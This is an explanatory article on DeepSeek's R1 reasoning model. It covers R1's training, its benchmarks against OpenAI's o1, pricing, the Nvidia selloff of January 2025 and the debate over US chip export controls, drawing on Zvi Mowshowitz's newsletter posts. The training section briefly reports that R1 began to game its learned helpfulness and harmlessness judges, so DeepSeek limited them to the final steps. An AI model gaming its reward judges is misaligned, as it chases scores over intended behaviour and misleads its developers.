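# The DeepSeek R1 Shock of January 2025 and Zvi Mowshowitz's "AI #101: The Shallow End"

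## What was DeepSeek R1, and what did "AI #101" say about it?

DeepSeek R1 is a large language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released on 20 January 2025. It is a reasoning model, trained to work through a problem at length before answering, in text called its chain of thought. R1 also has open weights, which means that DeepSeek published the model's trained parameters and anyone can download, run and alter it. The best-known earlier reasoning model was o1, which OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had released a few months before. OpenAI kept o1's weights and chain of thought private. R1 came close to o1 on many tests and cost far less to use. A week after R1's release, DeepSeek's phone app topped Apple's US chart of free apps, and Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, lost 17% of its market value in a day.

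Few people outside the field knew DeepSeek. On 23 January, VentureBeat's *Why everyone in AI is freaking out about DeepSeek* (2025) described it as a subsidiary of High-Flyer Capital Management, a hedge fund started in 2015 that trades on mathematical models. DeepSeek's founder and chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, had no obvious plan for making money from a model that anyone could copy. The company said it aimed to build open-source artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

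Zvi Mowshowitz writes a newsletter about AI and its risks, centred on a numbered weekly roundup. The roundup consists largely of short quotations from researchers, investors and policy people, with his replies. He covers large stories in separate posts, and he wrote several about DeepSeek. *AI #101: The Shallow End* (2025), the roundup of 30 January, therefore contains much less about DeepSeek than its date would suggest.

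### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek built R1 on V3, the general language model it had released in December 2024. V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token (a word or part of a word). DeepSeek trained V3's base version on 14.8 trillion tokens of text. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek then developed R1.

DeepSeek began with a trial model, R1-Zero. Models were usually taught to reason by being shown solutions worked out by people, but R1-Zero learned by reinforcement learning alone, in which the model attempts a problem, a program scores the attempt, and an update makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The program scored attempts by fixed rules, comparing the final answer with the known one for mathematics problems and running the code against test cases for programming problems. A second reward of equal weight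 went to responses that put the reasoning inside a pair of marker tags. Neither reward scored the reasoning itself. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs, which it could not reliably check, and avoided using another neural network as the judge, because models in long training runs learn to exploit such a judge's mistakes.

For each question the model wrote sixteen answers, and the algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization, graded each answer against the other fifteen. If *r* is an answer's reward, its "advantage" is

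*A* = (*r* − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

Suppose four of the sixteen answers are right and score 1, and the rest score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The update pushes the model towards the four right answers and, more gently, away from the twelve wrong ones. If all sixteen get the same score, the model learns nothing from the question. Two other terms in the formula limit how far the model can move in one update. The method is attractive because it needs less computing power than the standard alternative, which uses a second network, usually about as large as the first, to estimate how well each answer is going.

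Over 10,400 such steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew longer, and it began checking its own work. It rarely used the word "wait" early in training but used it often after about step 8,000. Guo and colleagues call this an "aha moment" and take it as a sign of the power of reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz was less impressed in *On DeepSeek's r1*, arguing that the text a model trains on is full of ordinary problem-solving strategies, so rewarding right answers should bring them out. A later revision of the DeepSeek paper gives this view some support. It says that V3's training data contained a lot of mathematical and coding material, including reasoning traces, and that some of the web pages included answers written by OpenAI's models.

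R1-Zero was hard to read. It mixed English and Chinese within one chain of thought and did poorly at writing and general questions. DeepSeek turned it into R1 in four stages:

1. It collected a few thousand of R1-Zero's correct solutions, had people and V3 rewrite them in a conversational first-person style, and trained V3's base version on the result.
2. It ran reinforcement learning again, with an extra reward equal to the share of words in the chain of thought that were in the intended language. This cost a little performance.
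3. It sampled many answers from the resulting model and kept the correct ones, about 600,000 in all. To these it added some 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other general tasks, and trained on the lot.
4. It ran a last round of reinforcement learning, which kept the automatic checks for reasoning and used learned judges of helpfulness and harmlessness for everything else. The learned judges came in only for the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because R1 began to game them if they stayed longer.

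The repair lowered some scores along the way. After the first stage, the AIME score had dropped to 59.0%, which the paper attributes to the small number of rewritten solutions. Reinforcement learning in the second stage brought it back to 74.0%, and later work raised it to R1's final 79.8%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions, R1 never regained R1-Zero's 75.8% and finished at 71.5%. The qualities a customer would notice improved greatly. On one test of following instructions, for example, the score rose from 46.6% to 83.3%.

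The rewriting in the first stage matters for how people received R1. Mowshowitz found its chain of thought "very human, very straightforward" and often preferred reading it to the answer. Guo and colleagues say they chose the first-person style mainly to please users. They say it reflects DeepSeek's engineering, not humanlike intelligence, and may lead users to trust the model more than they should.

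DeepSeek also used the roughly 800,000 examples from the third stage to train six smaller models, based on Alibaba's Qwen or Meta's Llama, with between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters. Training one model on the outputs of another is called distillation. These models had no reinforcement learning of their own, but according to DeepSeek's model card for R1, the 32-billion-parameter version scored 72.6% on AIME, against 63.6% for OpenAI's o1-mini. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's skill was narrow. It beat OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o on AIME by 28.9% to 9.3%, but scored about half as high as GPT-4o on a programming test.

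### R1 beside o1

DeepSeek (2025), in its release announcement, put R1's performance "on par with OpenAI-o1". Its own paper has the figures, here as percentages of questions or tasks that each model got right:

| Benchmark | Subject | V3 | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | competition mathematics | 39.2 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| GPQA Diamond | doctoral-level science | 59.1 | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| Aider-Polyglot | editing code in several languages | 49.6 | 53.3 | 61.7 |
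| SimpleQA | obscure facts | 24.9 | 30.1 | 47.0 |

So the claim of parity holds for mathematics, and very nearly for programming contests, where R1 was rated 2029 and o1 2061. Elsewhere o1 was ahead, and its lead on factual knowledge was wide. DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's published reports instead of running the model itself, because access from mainland China was difficult, so the two companies' test conditions may differ.

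In *On DeepSeek's r1*, Mowshowitz judged R1 "still a notch below o1" in output quality, and further behind o1 Pro, a version of o1 that used more computation, and the upcoming o3. This fits the table fairly well, though he based his judgment mostly on using the model and on other users' reports. Teortaxes, a pseudonymous commentator generally warm towards DeepSeek, thought o1 was clearly ahead on work that takes many turns, because R1 tended to mistake its own earlier remarks for the user's. Some reports favoured R1. In one user's private test, it scored 67% and o1-preview, the first public version of o1, scored 58%. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, acknowledged that DeepSeek had produced "an o1-level reasoning model". Mowshowitz quotes Chen in *DeepSeek: Lemon, It's Wednesday*, where he also quotes Ethan Mollick, a business-school professor who judged R1 very good but not generally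 better than o1 or Claude, the model made by OpenAI's rival Anthropic.

Even a notch below the best models, R1 was remarkable for a free download. On 27 January Mowshowitz called it "by far the best open model of any kind" and was using it for a large share of his everyday questions.

### Was R1 thirty times cheaper, or ten?

Developers pay for these models by the token, and the tokens a model writes (output) cost more than the tokens they send it (input). VentureBeat's *Open-source DeepSeek-R1 uses pure reinforcement learning to match OpenAI o1* gives the same list prices as Mowshowitz. A million input tokens cost $15 with o1 and $0.55 with R1, and a million output tokens cost $60 with o1 and $2.19 with R1. For both kinds of token, o1 cost about 27 times as much as R1, which people rounded up to 30.

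Mowshowitz then cut the figure to about ten. The argument was that R1's customers pay for the chain of thought as well as for the answer. Mowshowitz had asked R1 how much of its output was chain of thought, and it estimated 60% to 80%. Someone who wants only the answer is therefore paying $2.19 for a million tokens of which perhaps 300,000 are any use. (On those shares the ratio would in fact fall to somewhere between 5.5 and 11, so ten is near the favourable end.)

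But o1's customers paid for its reasoning too. The programmer Simon Willison's *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* pointed out in September 2024, when the first o1 models appeared, that the reasoning tokens are invisible but "still billed and counted as output tokens". OpenAI's current guide for developers, *Reasoning models*, describes the same rule. DeepSeek's price page, as reproduced in Apidog's *DeepSeek API*, charges the same rate for chain of thought and answer. The overhead therefore applies to both models, and if they reason at similar length it cancels out and the ratio returns to 27. For the ratio to fall to ten, R1 would have to write about 2.7 times as many tokens as o1 for the same job. If anything, R1 has the advantage, because its customers can read the reasoning they pay for.

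The cost of a task depends on how many tokens a model uses as well as the price of each, so the best comparison is the bill for actual work. *On DeepSeek's r1* cites a test by the researcher Karthik Valmeekam, who ran R1 on a set of planning puzzles called PlanBench. R1 did about as well as o1-preview at a twenty-first of the cost. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet charges five to seven times as much per token as R1, but it cost a fifth as much on the same puzzles because it does not reason at length and wrote far less. It also did badly. R1 cost a little over half as much as o1-mini, OpenAI's smaller and cheaper reasoning model. "More than twenty times cheaper" is therefore a fair summary of R1 against o1 and o1-preview, and ten times is too low.

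### From V3 to "Don't Panic"

Mowshowitz's posts make more sense in order, since each one answers a different stage of the excitement.

- **26 December 2024.** DeepSeek releases V3, by the date in Sim's catalogue of AI models. Mowshowitz covers it on 31 December.
- **11 January 2025.** DeepSeek's phone app comes out, to little notice.
- **20 January, a Monday.** DeepSeek releases R1, its paper and the six distilled models. *On DeepSeek's r1* follows within the week and goes through the paper, the price and the risks.
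- **24 January.** R1 shares first place with o1 and a Google model on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between anonymous answers, once the site corrects for style. Mowshowitz considers the site's rankings deeply flawed.
- **27 January, a Monday.** The app is now top of Apple's store and technology shares are falling, as Scientific American's *Why DeepSeek's AI Model Just Became the Top-Rated App in the U.S.* reports. Mowshowitz publishes *DeepSeek: Panic at the App Store* with Nvidia down 11%; it closes down 16.91%. The post deals with the market, with DeepSeek's motives and with the "$5.5 million" that V3 supposedly cost. It also takes up the Jevons paradox, the case in which using a resource more efficiently raises total use of it.
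- **29 January.** *DeepSeek: Lemon, It's Wednesday* returns to the cost figure and collects the replies of OpenAI's staff.
- **30 January.** "AI #101" appears.
- **31 January.** *DeepSeek: Don't Panic* takes up the policy response. That includes a call for America to race China to AGI by way of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable AI systems, which then do the same.

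The model did not change between 20 and 27 January, but many more people heard of it. *Panic at the App Store* quotes the investor Olivia Moore, who said the app was getting about 300,000 downloads a day worldwide when it had just entered Apple's top ten; Claude's app had taken a month to get that many. Mowshowitz gives mostly mundane reasons for the app's popularity. It was good, free and without advertisements, it showed its chain of thought, and the panic itself was publicity. Mollick added that many of the new users had tried only the weaker free models, so this was the first time they saw what a reasoning model could do. Mowshowitz also checked Android, where the app had reached only eleventh place.

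### What "AI #101" kept

"AI #101" defers all coverage of China, DeepSeek and R1, including policy responses, to "tomorrow". Its 29 parts cover other news, including everyday uses of chatbots, jobs, new products, regulation and AI safety. The safety items include the resignation of an OpenAI safety researcher. Mowshowitz remarks that some of the news already feels as if it came from another time.

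"AI #101" still touched on DeepSeek in passing. Two weeks earlier, Dave Karsten had described talking to successful people at house parties in Washington who had tried ChatGPT at its launch, been unimpressed, and never gone back to it. He heard "AI is all hype" more often than "we need to beat China". Mowshowitz now reports "a lot more 'beat China' all of a sudden", and adds that most of the city still thinks AI is hype. This impression comes from conversations, not a survey, but it describes people who, oddly, wanted to win a race in a technology they did not expect to amount to much.

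Mowshowitz also used R1 to dispute the investor Paul Graham's prediction that AI would end writer's block by supplying everyone's first draft. He argued that R1 cannot write a usable draft for someone who does not already know what to say. Still, the post lists R1 among the models worth using, along with Claude, Gemini and o1. Mowshowitz was much less enthusiastic about two other new Chinese models, from ByteDance and Alibaba. He had seen their benchmark scores but was waiting for someone to report that they were good, as people had done for R1 within days.

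The most substantial passage compares R1 with Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, a reasoning model that Google had just upgraded. Like R1, it showed its chain of thought. It could take in a million tokens at once and cost even less than R1. One commentator called it better than R1 on every measure of cost and performance. The forecaster Peter Wildeford more cautiously placed R1 on a continuum, as neither the cheapest reasoning model (Google's) nor the best (o1 Pro), and said he had seen nothing to show that DeepSeek was "truly some outlier that US labs can't also easily do". Mowshowitz quotes this without objecting and concludes that people were not giving Google's model a fair trial.

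Mowshowitz also plays down Google's discount, arguing that a query costs almost nothing compared with the value of the user's time. This seems to conflict with *On DeepSeek's r1*, which had argued that reasoning models are the exception, where "cheaper really can mean better". The two views can be reconciled by comparing the savings. A question that takes 10,000 tokens of reasoning costs about 60 cents with o1 and about 2 cents with R1. Someone who asks a lot of questions will notice that difference, and a company running millions of them certainly will. Switching from R1 to something even cheaper would save a single user only a cent or two per question.

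Wildeford's doubt was well supported. OpenAI was selling a stronger reasoning model before R1 existed, and Google had a cheaper one. But of the three models, only R1 could be downloaded, an advantage Mowshowitz acknowledges in half a sentence of his comparison.

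## Why did Nvidia's shares fall 17%, and did the $5.6 million figure justify it?

Much of the alarm came from a cost figure that DeepSeek had published a month earlier for a different model. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) put the cost of training V3 at $5.576 million. By late January, people were quoting this as the full cost of creating R1 and comparing it with the billions that American companies were spending on AI.

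### How DeepSeek got to $5.6 million

The figure is the number of hours that DeepSeek's chips ran, multiplied by a rental price. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to comply with the US limits then in force. Each trillion tokens of text kept those chips busy for 3.7 days, or about 180,000 chip-hours, so 14.8 trillion tokens took 2,664,000. DeepSeek spent another 119,000 on teaching V3 to handle longer texts and 5,000 on the final stage, which turns a raw model into a usable assistant. At an assumed $2 an hour:

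(2,664,000 + 119,000 + 5,000) × $2 = $5,576,000.

The reported 2.8 million chip-hours are believable, though some people doubted them. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* checks them with a standard rule of about six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token. With 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, that comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The chips could do this in 55 days at only about 23% of their top speed, so Epoch AI was puzzled that the run had cost so much. Formulas in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) that use a model's size and data give a similar estimate of 2.5 million chip-hours.

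People took the $5.6 million figure to include more than it did. DeepSeek stated in the same report that the figure left out earlier research and trial runs. In *DeepSeek: Lemon, It's Wednesday*, Mowshowitz adds that it also left out the staff, the data, the step from V3 to R1 and the cluster of chips. DeepSeek owned its cluster and had tuned it closely to its own software, so a rival with $5.6 million to spend on rented chips could not simply have repeated the run.

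Nobody outside DeepSeek knew in January what the step from V3 to R1 had cost. Epoch AI estimated about $1 million. In *DeepSeek Debates*, written for the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) suspected that DeepSeek had withheld the figure because it would show that the company had more chips than people thought. In September 2025, Nature published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper by Guo, Yang and colleagues, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. The revised *DeepSeek-R1* reports 101,000 chip-hours for R1-Zero, 5,000 for producing training examples and 41,000 for R1, which comes to $294,000 at the same $2 an hour. The total of 147,000 chip-hours is about a twentieth of V3's, so the suspicion looks mistaken. Epoch AI's estimate was too high partly because it assumed 64 answers to each question, while DeepSeek had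 used 16.

The CTV News headline *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* could lead readers to make the opposite mistake, because $294,000 is enough to train R1 only if you already have V3.

Patel and colleagues estimate DeepSeek's total spending at about $1.6 billion on servers and $944 million on running them. This covers about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, a generation that includes the H800. The total, about $2.5 billion, is more than 450 times the $5.6 million figure for V3, though they say they are "confident" only that the chips cost more than $500 million. DeepSeek also shares the chips with its parent, High-Flyer, and uses them for research and for serving customers, so the $2.5 billion covers much more than V3, the only model included in the $5.6 million.

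V3's final training run was still cheap compared with other companies'. Marco Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, quotes estimates of $79 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and $170 million, or 30 times V3's cost, for the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1. But the journalist Timothy Lee, in Understanding AI's *I don't believe DeepSeek crashed Nvidia's stock*, gives an industry estimate of 30 million chip-hours for the same Llama model. That is 11 times V3's hours and would cost $60 million at DeepSeek's rate of $2 per chip-hour. Much of the thirtyfold gap therefore seems to come from the assumed price of a chip-hour.

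### Amodei's trend argument

Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, accepted the $5.6 million and argued that it was nothing out of the ordinary. Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, and he published the essay on 29 January. He starts from the fact that the cost of training a model of any given quality keeps falling as researchers find better methods, by his estimate about fourfold a year. The American models he compares with V3, GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were roughly a year old. An equally good model should therefore have cost about a quarter as much. But V3 was not equally good, and Amodei puts it about a factor of two behind, which should halve the cost again:

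4 (a year of progress) × 2 (lower quality) = 8.

So a model that cost an eighth as much as its American rivals was on trend.

All of these inputs come from Amodei, who runs a competitor of DeepSeek. He introduces the fourfold rate with "I'd guess" and the factor of two with "let's say", and he gives Sonnet's cost only as "a few $10M's". A 2020 paper from his team estimated a rate of 1.68-fold a year, although that covered only algorithms and he thinks progress has since sped up. Using 1.68 reduces the expected saving from eightfold to 3.4-fold.

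Amodei's dates also slightly favor his argument. He says Anthropic trained Sonnet 9 to 12 months before he wrote, but DeepSeek trained V3 in November and December, so the gap was about seven to ten months. At fourfold a year, that makes the expected saving 4.5 to 6.3 times. If Sonnet cost $30 million, V3 was 5.4 times cheaper, which is on the trend. If Sonnet cost $50 million, V3 was nine times cheaper, which is somewhat ahead of it. Amodei's broad point holds, but not his stronger claim that DeepSeek was "on-trend at best".

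The comparison with Meta is more favorable to DeepSeek. V3 used an eleventh of the chip-hours that Llama 3.1 did, and Lee doubts that Llama was the better model. Meta released Llama 3.1 about half a year before V3, and the trend explains only a twofold saving over that time.

Training costs had been falling for years while chip sales rose, because, as Amodei argues, AI companies spend the savings on training better models. Nvidia's investors had more reason to consider this trend than whether DeepSeek was slightly ahead of it.

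### The selloff

Nvidia closed down 16.91% on Monday 27 January. A Bloomberg story in The Edge Singapore put the loss at $589 billion, the largest one-day loss in US stock market history. The previous record was also Nvidia's, $279 billion in September 2024. On Tuesday the shares rose 8.8%, recovering about 43% of the loss. Shares worth $100 on Friday were worth $83.09 on Monday and $90.40 on Tuesday. Mowshowitz says the rise recovered half the loss, but it started from a lower price. Later in the week the shares fell about another 5%, reportedly because the Trump administration was considering limits on the H20, the chip that Nvidia could still sell to China. Mowshowitz thought that fall made sense.

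Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy, compared share prices across the industry. The table also includes Lee's figures for AMD and TSMC, and the Apple figure that Mowshowitz quotes.

| Company or index | Main connection with AI | Change on 27 January |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | designs AI chips | −16.9% |
| TSMC | makes chips for Nvidia and others | −12% |
| SOX index | semiconductor companies | −9.1% |
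| AMD | Nvidia's rival | −6% |
| Alphabet | buys chips and makes its own, develops models | −4.2% |
| Microsoft | buys chips, invests in OpenAI | −2.1% |
| S&P 500 | large US companies | −1.5% |
| Amazon | buys chips and makes its own | +0.2% |
| Meta | buys chips, releases open models | +1.9% |
| Apple | runs AI on phones | +3.2% |

A full event study would subtract from each share's price change the part expected from the wider market's movement. Taboga does not do this and says the figures are descriptive, not estimates of what R1 caused. For Nvidia the correction would be small. Even if its shares usually moved twice as far as the market, a 1.5% fall in the S&P 500 would explain only three of the 17 percentage points.

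### Which explanation fits?

The share price moves look most like a response to a fall in expected demand for AI computing. Companies that sell it lost the most, while two of the largest buyers, Meta and Amazon, gained slightly. *Nvidia Wipes out Nearly $600 Billion in Market Value* (Li, 2025) reports a similar view from the bank Jefferies, which thought DeepSeek had punctured some of the euphoria about data-centre spending. A week earlier, Meta and Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre venture, had announced huge commitments.

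Taboga's comparison with July 2026 also supports this. That month, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which was about as close to the best models as R1 had been but did not have R1's very low price. Nvidia fell only 4.6%, and shares in other Chinese AI companies fell the most. The comparison is rough because renewed fighting between the US and Iran and a wider fall in chip stocks also affected share prices that week.

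AMD's shares fell 6%, which suggests that investors did not expect Nvidia to lose customers to other chipmakers. Apple's shares rose. The engineer Alex Cheema pointed out that Apple's M2 Ultra chip offered memory for running R1 at about a twelfth of the price per gigabyte of Nvidia's H100. Mowshowitz doubted that this was the reason for Apple's rise. He thought Apple gained because it needs good AI on its phones but does not need to build the best models itself.

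Roon, a pseudonymous commentator, suggested that investors now expected harsher sanctions on Nvidia's foreign sales. This probably contributed to Monday's fall. But the shares fell again, by less than a third as much, when news of possible H20 limits arrived, so investors had not fully allowed for the limits on Monday.

Lee suspected instead that someone had tipped off traders about President Trump's plans for tariffs on Taiwanese chips, which Trump announced later that Monday. Lee could not see why Wall Street would take a week to react to R1, or why a model trained on Nvidia's chips was bad for Nvidia. He also noted that the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC fell 12%, and that the announcement itself caused no second selloff. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, called for the financial regulator to find the culprits.

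TSMC also makes Apple's chips, yet Apple rose, which counts against the tariff explanation. Nvidia also gained 8.8% on the first trading day after the announcement, which is odd if the tariffs had caused the fall. Mowshowitz adds that Trump had already talked about such tariffs, and that a threat that might well be a bluff does not justify a 17% move. He was "rather confident" that insider trading was not the main cause, and the evidence for insider trading is mostly the timing.

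The delay that bothered Lee was longer than a week, because the $5.6 million figure had been public since December. The new factor over the weekend of 25 January was publicity. *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026) places the peak of public attention on 27 January, but it takes that date from the app-store ranking, the press and the selloff itself, so it cannot show that attention rose before the shares fell. Daniel Eth, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thought chip stocks would have risen if newspapers had presented R1 as proof that AI was not "hitting a wall", though this cannot be tested. Press coverage explains how an old number could move prices. It is also compatible with the first explanation, since the coverage spread the belief that AI would need fewer chips.

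### Did the price move the wrong way?

Mowshowitz thought Nvidia's shares should have risen, not just fallen less. R1 showed that an Nvidia chip could do more useful work than people had believed, which ought to make the chips more valuable. Nvidia would presumably also have fallen on the opposite news, that AI had stopped improving, and he thinks it cannot be right for the shares to fall on both. Amodei called the drop "baffling". *Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns* (2025) reports that Nvidia itself praised R1 as an example of "test time scaling", which means getting better answers by using more computing on each question.

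The thought experiment is weaker than it looks, because bad news and good news about AI could both lower Nvidia's share price. Demand for chips depends on how much AI work people want and how much chip time each piece of work takes. People may want less AI work if AI stops improving, and each piece of work takes less chip time if AI becomes more efficient. The effect of greater efficiency on demand depends on how much use grows as the cost falls, which is the subject of the Jevons paradox.

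Suppose a company buys a million answers a month at 10 cents each, for $100,000, and the cost per answer then falls tenfold to one cent. If the company now buys five million answers, it spends $50,000. If it buys ten million, it spends the same $100,000 as before, and if it buys 30 million, it spends $300,000. Spending rises only if use grows more than tenfold. In general, if the cost falls by a factor *k* and use grows by a factor *k*^*e*, spending changes by a factor

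*k*^(*e* − 1).

Cheaper AI can raise or lower total spending on AI, depending on *e*, which economists call the elasticity of demand. If AI becomes ten times cheaper (*k* = 10), use grows twentyfold and spending doubles when *e* = 1.3, but use grows only fivefold and spending halves when *e* = 0.7.

There were reasons to expect an elasticity above one. Lee points out that computing became vastly cheaper over sixty years while companies like Intel grew. Reasoning models also give better answers when they write more tokens, so people can spend some of the saving on longer reasoning. Patel and colleagues thought the Jevons argument was "overhyped" but closer to the truth than the idea of a chip glut. They reported on 31 January that DeepSeek's models were already pushing up prices for Nvidia's H100 and H200.

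R1's low price also made the saving in chips look larger than it was. Epoch AI attributes most of the price gap between R1 and o1 to OpenAI's high markup. If the price of an answer falls to a tenth but the chip time it needs falls only to a third, usage only has to triple to keep the same number of chips busy.

The best argument for selling also starts from lower markups. Nvidia's customers were paying for chips partly with money from investors who expected AI companies to make large profits. A free model nearly as good as o1 threatened those profits, and Roon listed this among the plausible reasons for the fall. Nvidia was worth about $3.5 trillion on the Friday before, a price that already reflected expectations of a lot of growth. A seller only had to believe that spending on chips might grow more slowly than expected, not that it would shrink. If investors had previously ignored the possibility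 that Nvidia would be worth a third as much, and now gave it a one-in-four chance, the shares should have fallen by ¼ × ⅔, or about 17%.

One in four seems high for a week when industry sources said DeepSeek was not changing their plans to buy chips, according to the bank Morgan Stanley, which Mowshowitz quotes. A smaller fall would have been easier to defend.

### Chip spending since then

Spending on chips kept rising. According to Taboga, Nvidia's revenue was $44 billion in the quarter to April 2025 and $82 billion in the same quarter of 2026. Nvidia's market value passed $5 trillion in October 2025. Weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use many companies' models, rose from 0.53 trillion tokens in January 2025 to 58 trillion in July 2026.

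Taboga calls this "Jevons paradox in practice". It certainly refutes the prediction that demand for chips would fall. It is harder to say whether lower costs caused the growth, because models also became much more capable over those eighteen months, and AI agents that work through long tasks use far more tokens than chatbots do. The figures also reflect OpenRouter's own growth as a business.

Chip stocks still had setbacks. According to Taboga, the SOX index fell 5.8% between 15 and 17 July 2026, around Kimi K3's release, compared with 9.1% in the R1 selloff.

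Whether the sellers of January 2025 were rational depends on what they could have known at the time, not on how chip stocks moved later. A seller who gave a slump in chip demand a one-in-four chance would have thought Nvidia's later growth the most likely outcome, so that growth does not show that selling was irrational. Likewise, a fall in chip stocks eighteen months later does not show that people who sold because of R1 were right. Given what investors could have known, the argument about AI companies' profits was reasonable, though it probably did not justify a 17% fall. The $5.6 million figure was a poor reason to sell, because DeepSeek had explained in December what the figure left out.

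## Did R1 show that export controls had failed and that China had caught up?

The United States had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. When a Chinese company nearly matched OpenAI's best-known reasoning model, many people concluded that the restrictions did not work. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* goes further, arguing that they may be speeding up China's progress. It also quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment". Harlan Stewart, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *DeepSeek: Lemon, It's Wednesday*, joked that it was as if the Soviets had told everyone how to build a Sputnik and given them away for free, after America had already worked out how to make a bigger one.

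### Which chips did DeepSeek use?

DeepSeek reported using H800s for both V3 and R1. The H800 existed because of a gap in the first US export rules. Gregory Allen explained in his *Written Testimony* to a House committee that those rules covered chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed at which chips exchange data. Nvidia therefore slowed the connections on its standard chip, the H100, and sold the result in China as the H800. Amodei told the newsletter ChinaTalk that Anthropic had noticed "quite early" that developers could train models in ways that got around the slower connections.

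*DeepSeek's Lesson* (RAND, 2025) says the Commerce Department realised its mistake within a month but did not ban the H800 until October 2023. *The H20 Problem*, from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, puts the H800's time on the market at nearly seven months.

| Nvidia chip | Main feature | When Nvidia could sell it to China |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | standard chip of its generation | never |
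| H800 | H100 with slower connections | 2023, until October |
| H20 | weak for training, good for running models | until April 2025, and again with a licence from that summer |
| H200 | H100 with more and faster memory | from January 2026, with conditions |

DeepSeek trained V3 in late 2024, about a year after the H800 ban. It could do so without breaking the ban, because the ban stopped new sales but let companies keep the chips they already owned. R1 is therefore good evidence that the 2022 rule was badly designed, but little evidence either way about the 2023 rule. The policy analyst Samuel Hammond, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *Panic at the App Store*, expected the controls to make a real difference only in 2025 and 2026, as new generations of chips came out. Dean Ball, another policy analyst, was sceptical of the controls in general but said that R1 did not show they were failing.

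DeepSeek probably had some banned chips too. Amodei, relying on Patel, said that about 10,000 of DeepSeek's 50,000 Hopper chips were H100s, which someone must have smuggled or bought through a shell company abroad. Nvidia said that DeepSeek's work fully complied with the controls. Alexandr Wang, who ran the data company Scale AI, claimed on television that all 50,000 were H100s, but Mowshowitz pointed out that Wang gave no evidence. Amodei had made the same claim in interviews and then corrected himself.

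### Loosen the controls, tighten them or cut all ties?

The investor Chamath Palihapitiya, who acknowledged a conflict of interest, wanted America to sell China chips for inference, which means running models that are already trained. Mowshowitz replied in *DeepSeek: Lemon, It's Wednesday* that companies can to a fair extent use the same computing power for inference and training. R1 supports his point, because its reinforcement learning consisted largely of generating sixteen answers to each question, which is inference. Amodei thought DeepSeek could have used H20s for part of that work. A rule that allowed inference chips and banned training chips would have made more sense before reasoning models.

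Mowshowitz and Amodei both wanted to keep the controls and enforce them better, and Amodei also wanted to ban the H20. Mowshowitz did not think selling chips to China would discourage it from making its own, because China was already trying as hard as it could.

Senator Josh Hawley proposed to go much further. His Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act would have banned imports and exports of AI technology between the two countries, American AI research in China and American investment in Chinese AI companies. Mowshowitz could not see how imports and exports could both be harmful. He thought Americans should take DeepSeek's results if the company wanted to give them away. Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer, offered R1 on its own platform that week.

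President Trump called R1 "a wake-up call for our industries" and promised that America would "dominate everything". He welcomed the prospect of cheaper AI but said nobody knew whether DeepSeek's low cost was real. David Sacks, his AI adviser, said R1 showed that Trump had been right to cancel President Biden's executive order on AI, which Sacks blamed for holding back American companies. Neither comment was about chips. Mowshowitz thought Sacks was badly confused about what the order had done, and he worried more about a reckless race with China than about Trump dropping the export controls.

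Before R1 came out, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, named "the embargo on high-end chips" as the company's main constraint. The argument about R1 had not started, so he was not trying to influence it, though he may have hoped for help from his own government. According to Mowshowitz, DeepSeek later used its new fame to ask for more computing infrastructure in China.

Liang's statement is awkward for people who think the controls sped China up. They argue that a chip shortage forced DeepSeek's engineers to use each chip better. Mowshowitz partly agrees, since he thinks DeepSeek gave up features such as image handling because it had to economise. Amodei disagrees. He credits DeepSeek's efficiency to talented engineers, and guessed that the big American companies had only two or three times as many chips. Even if the shortage did cause the improvements, a company with a third of its rivals'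 chips has to use them three times as efficiently to draw level. DeepSeek then published its methods, so its rivals could apply them to their larger stocks of chips.

### Amodei's case for controls

Amodei thought R1 made the controls more important. His argument in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* runs as follows:

1. Building AI that is smarter than almost all people at almost everything will take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars. It will most likely happen in 2026 or 2027.
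2. Several American companies will have that many chips.
3. China will not be able to make them in time. The Ascend chips made by the Chinese company Huawei are much weaker than Nvidia's, and Huawei may not be able to make enough even for Chinese customers.
4. China will not be able to smuggle them either. Smugglers can hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $10 billion.
5. So export controls will decide whether China gets millions of chips, and therefore whether the world has two AI powers or one.
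6. If there are two, China may direct more of its talent and money to military uses. With its large industrial base, it could then take the lead in everything.
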